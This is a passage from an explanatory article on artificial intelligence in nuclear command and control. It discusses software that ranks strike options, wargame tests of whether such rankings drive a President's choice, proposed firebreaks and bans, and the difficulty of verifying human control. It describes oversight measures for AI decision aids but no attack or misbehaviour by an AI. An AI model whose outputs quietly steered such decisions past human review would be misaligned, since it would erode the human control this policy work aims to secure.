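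The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reaches the more alarming conclusion that the kind of software that helped American forces find targets in Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground.

The documents it cites do not show that software from a company called Rhombus Power is part of nuclear command, and the claim that the software soon will be is an inference. A 2014 memorandum by the heads of the Army and Navy called for left-of-launch methods in missile defence. The Air Force gave Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for software to support strategic decisions, and a trade publication reported that the company tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. The company's software made about 32,000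 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were right. That leaves about 7,000 errors, or 19 a day, though how much they matter depends on what the software was predicting.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Scharre and Depp were discussing the American nuclear command system, while The New Republic mostly discusses intelligence and conventional weapons that could threaten another country's nuclear forces. A model's output might lead a President to bomb missile launchers with conventional weapons, and the enemy might respond with its remaining nuclear missiles. Most of the pledges would not apply to the President's decision, because it was not an order to use a nuclear weapon. Better information could also prevent such a mistake. Rhombus officials say their software once correctly classified activity at Pakistani bases that might have been mistaken for nuclear preparations.

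### Making a promise testable

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews of its own system. These are independent, periodic studies of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the organisation's September 2026 proposal, thinks artificial intelligence undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended and that testing can show whether it is reliable. A review would first have to find out where AI models are already in use, including in intelligence work outside the nuclear command system.

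Reviewers could test the ranked list's influence by running the same simulated crisis 20 times, each with a different experienced official playing the President. The two-warhead strike would be listed first in half the runs and the 60-warhead strike first in the rest. If 18 of the 20 officials approved whichever strike was listed first, the ranking would in effect be determining the choice, whereas if 18 chose the small strike wherever it appeared, the officials would be deciding for themselves. The reviewers could also measure how long the staff took to produce an option that was not on the list.

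Such a test would still be only a limited guide to a real crisis. Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no existing model or simulation captures the whole command system in such a crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

Another approach is to forbid particular uses. Kimball wants "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it, and wants warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also ban artificial intelligence from selecting targets for war plans and from adaptive targeting during a war. That last rule would forbid the ranked list even if an officer checked it carefully. In an earlier paper, *Assessing and managing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence*,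 the Nuclear Threat Initiative advised against automated retaliatory launch but treated other uses separately according to their risks.

Kimball also proposes independent audits and regular reports to a standing group of government experts. The November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today* has two features on the subject. One, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other is about reducing the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear operations.

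### Secrecy, verification and disputed terms

A ban on adaptive targeting would be the clearest of these rules, but it could make a graded response harder. Preparing a small new strike has been one of the slowest parts of nuclear command since the 1960s. A President who could not use software to prepare one might have only preplanned options, some of which may be larger than the situation requires. Kimball would answer that a limited nuclear war is unlikely to stay limited, so making one easier to plan is no benefit. Better evidence about software will not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about the old question of limited options.

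Verification is harder for software than for missiles. Satellites can count silos, and Kimball thinks governments could check a freeze on missile launchers and bombers from a distance. But satellites cannot photograph a ranking program, and its operators could replace it minutes after an inspector left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may be unable to verify one another's human control. Governments could more easily demonstrate that a warning computer is physically separate from the launch network, but an inspector would need to enter a command post to see this, and might learn how to attack the post.

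National reviews avoid this problem because they don't require foreigners to take part. They would reassure the government that ordered them more than its rivals, who would see at most a censored summary. A rival might still learn something from a published list of forbidden uses, even without proof that the government follows it.

States also disagree about what they would be verifying. Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control", "explainability" and "predictability" in international agreements, but an auditor needs a standard like these to judge whether the officer who pressed "accept" was in control. States could avoid this dispute by writing rules about observable actions, for example that two officers must review any machine-made list before a leader sees it and that the list must include an option to wait. An auditor could establish whether the officers had followed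 these rules, although officers could follow them and still be careless.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin these talks at their summit in Washington that September. The two governments announced a dialogue on artificial intelligence that month, but it would meet his request only if it covered the use of nuclear weapons.
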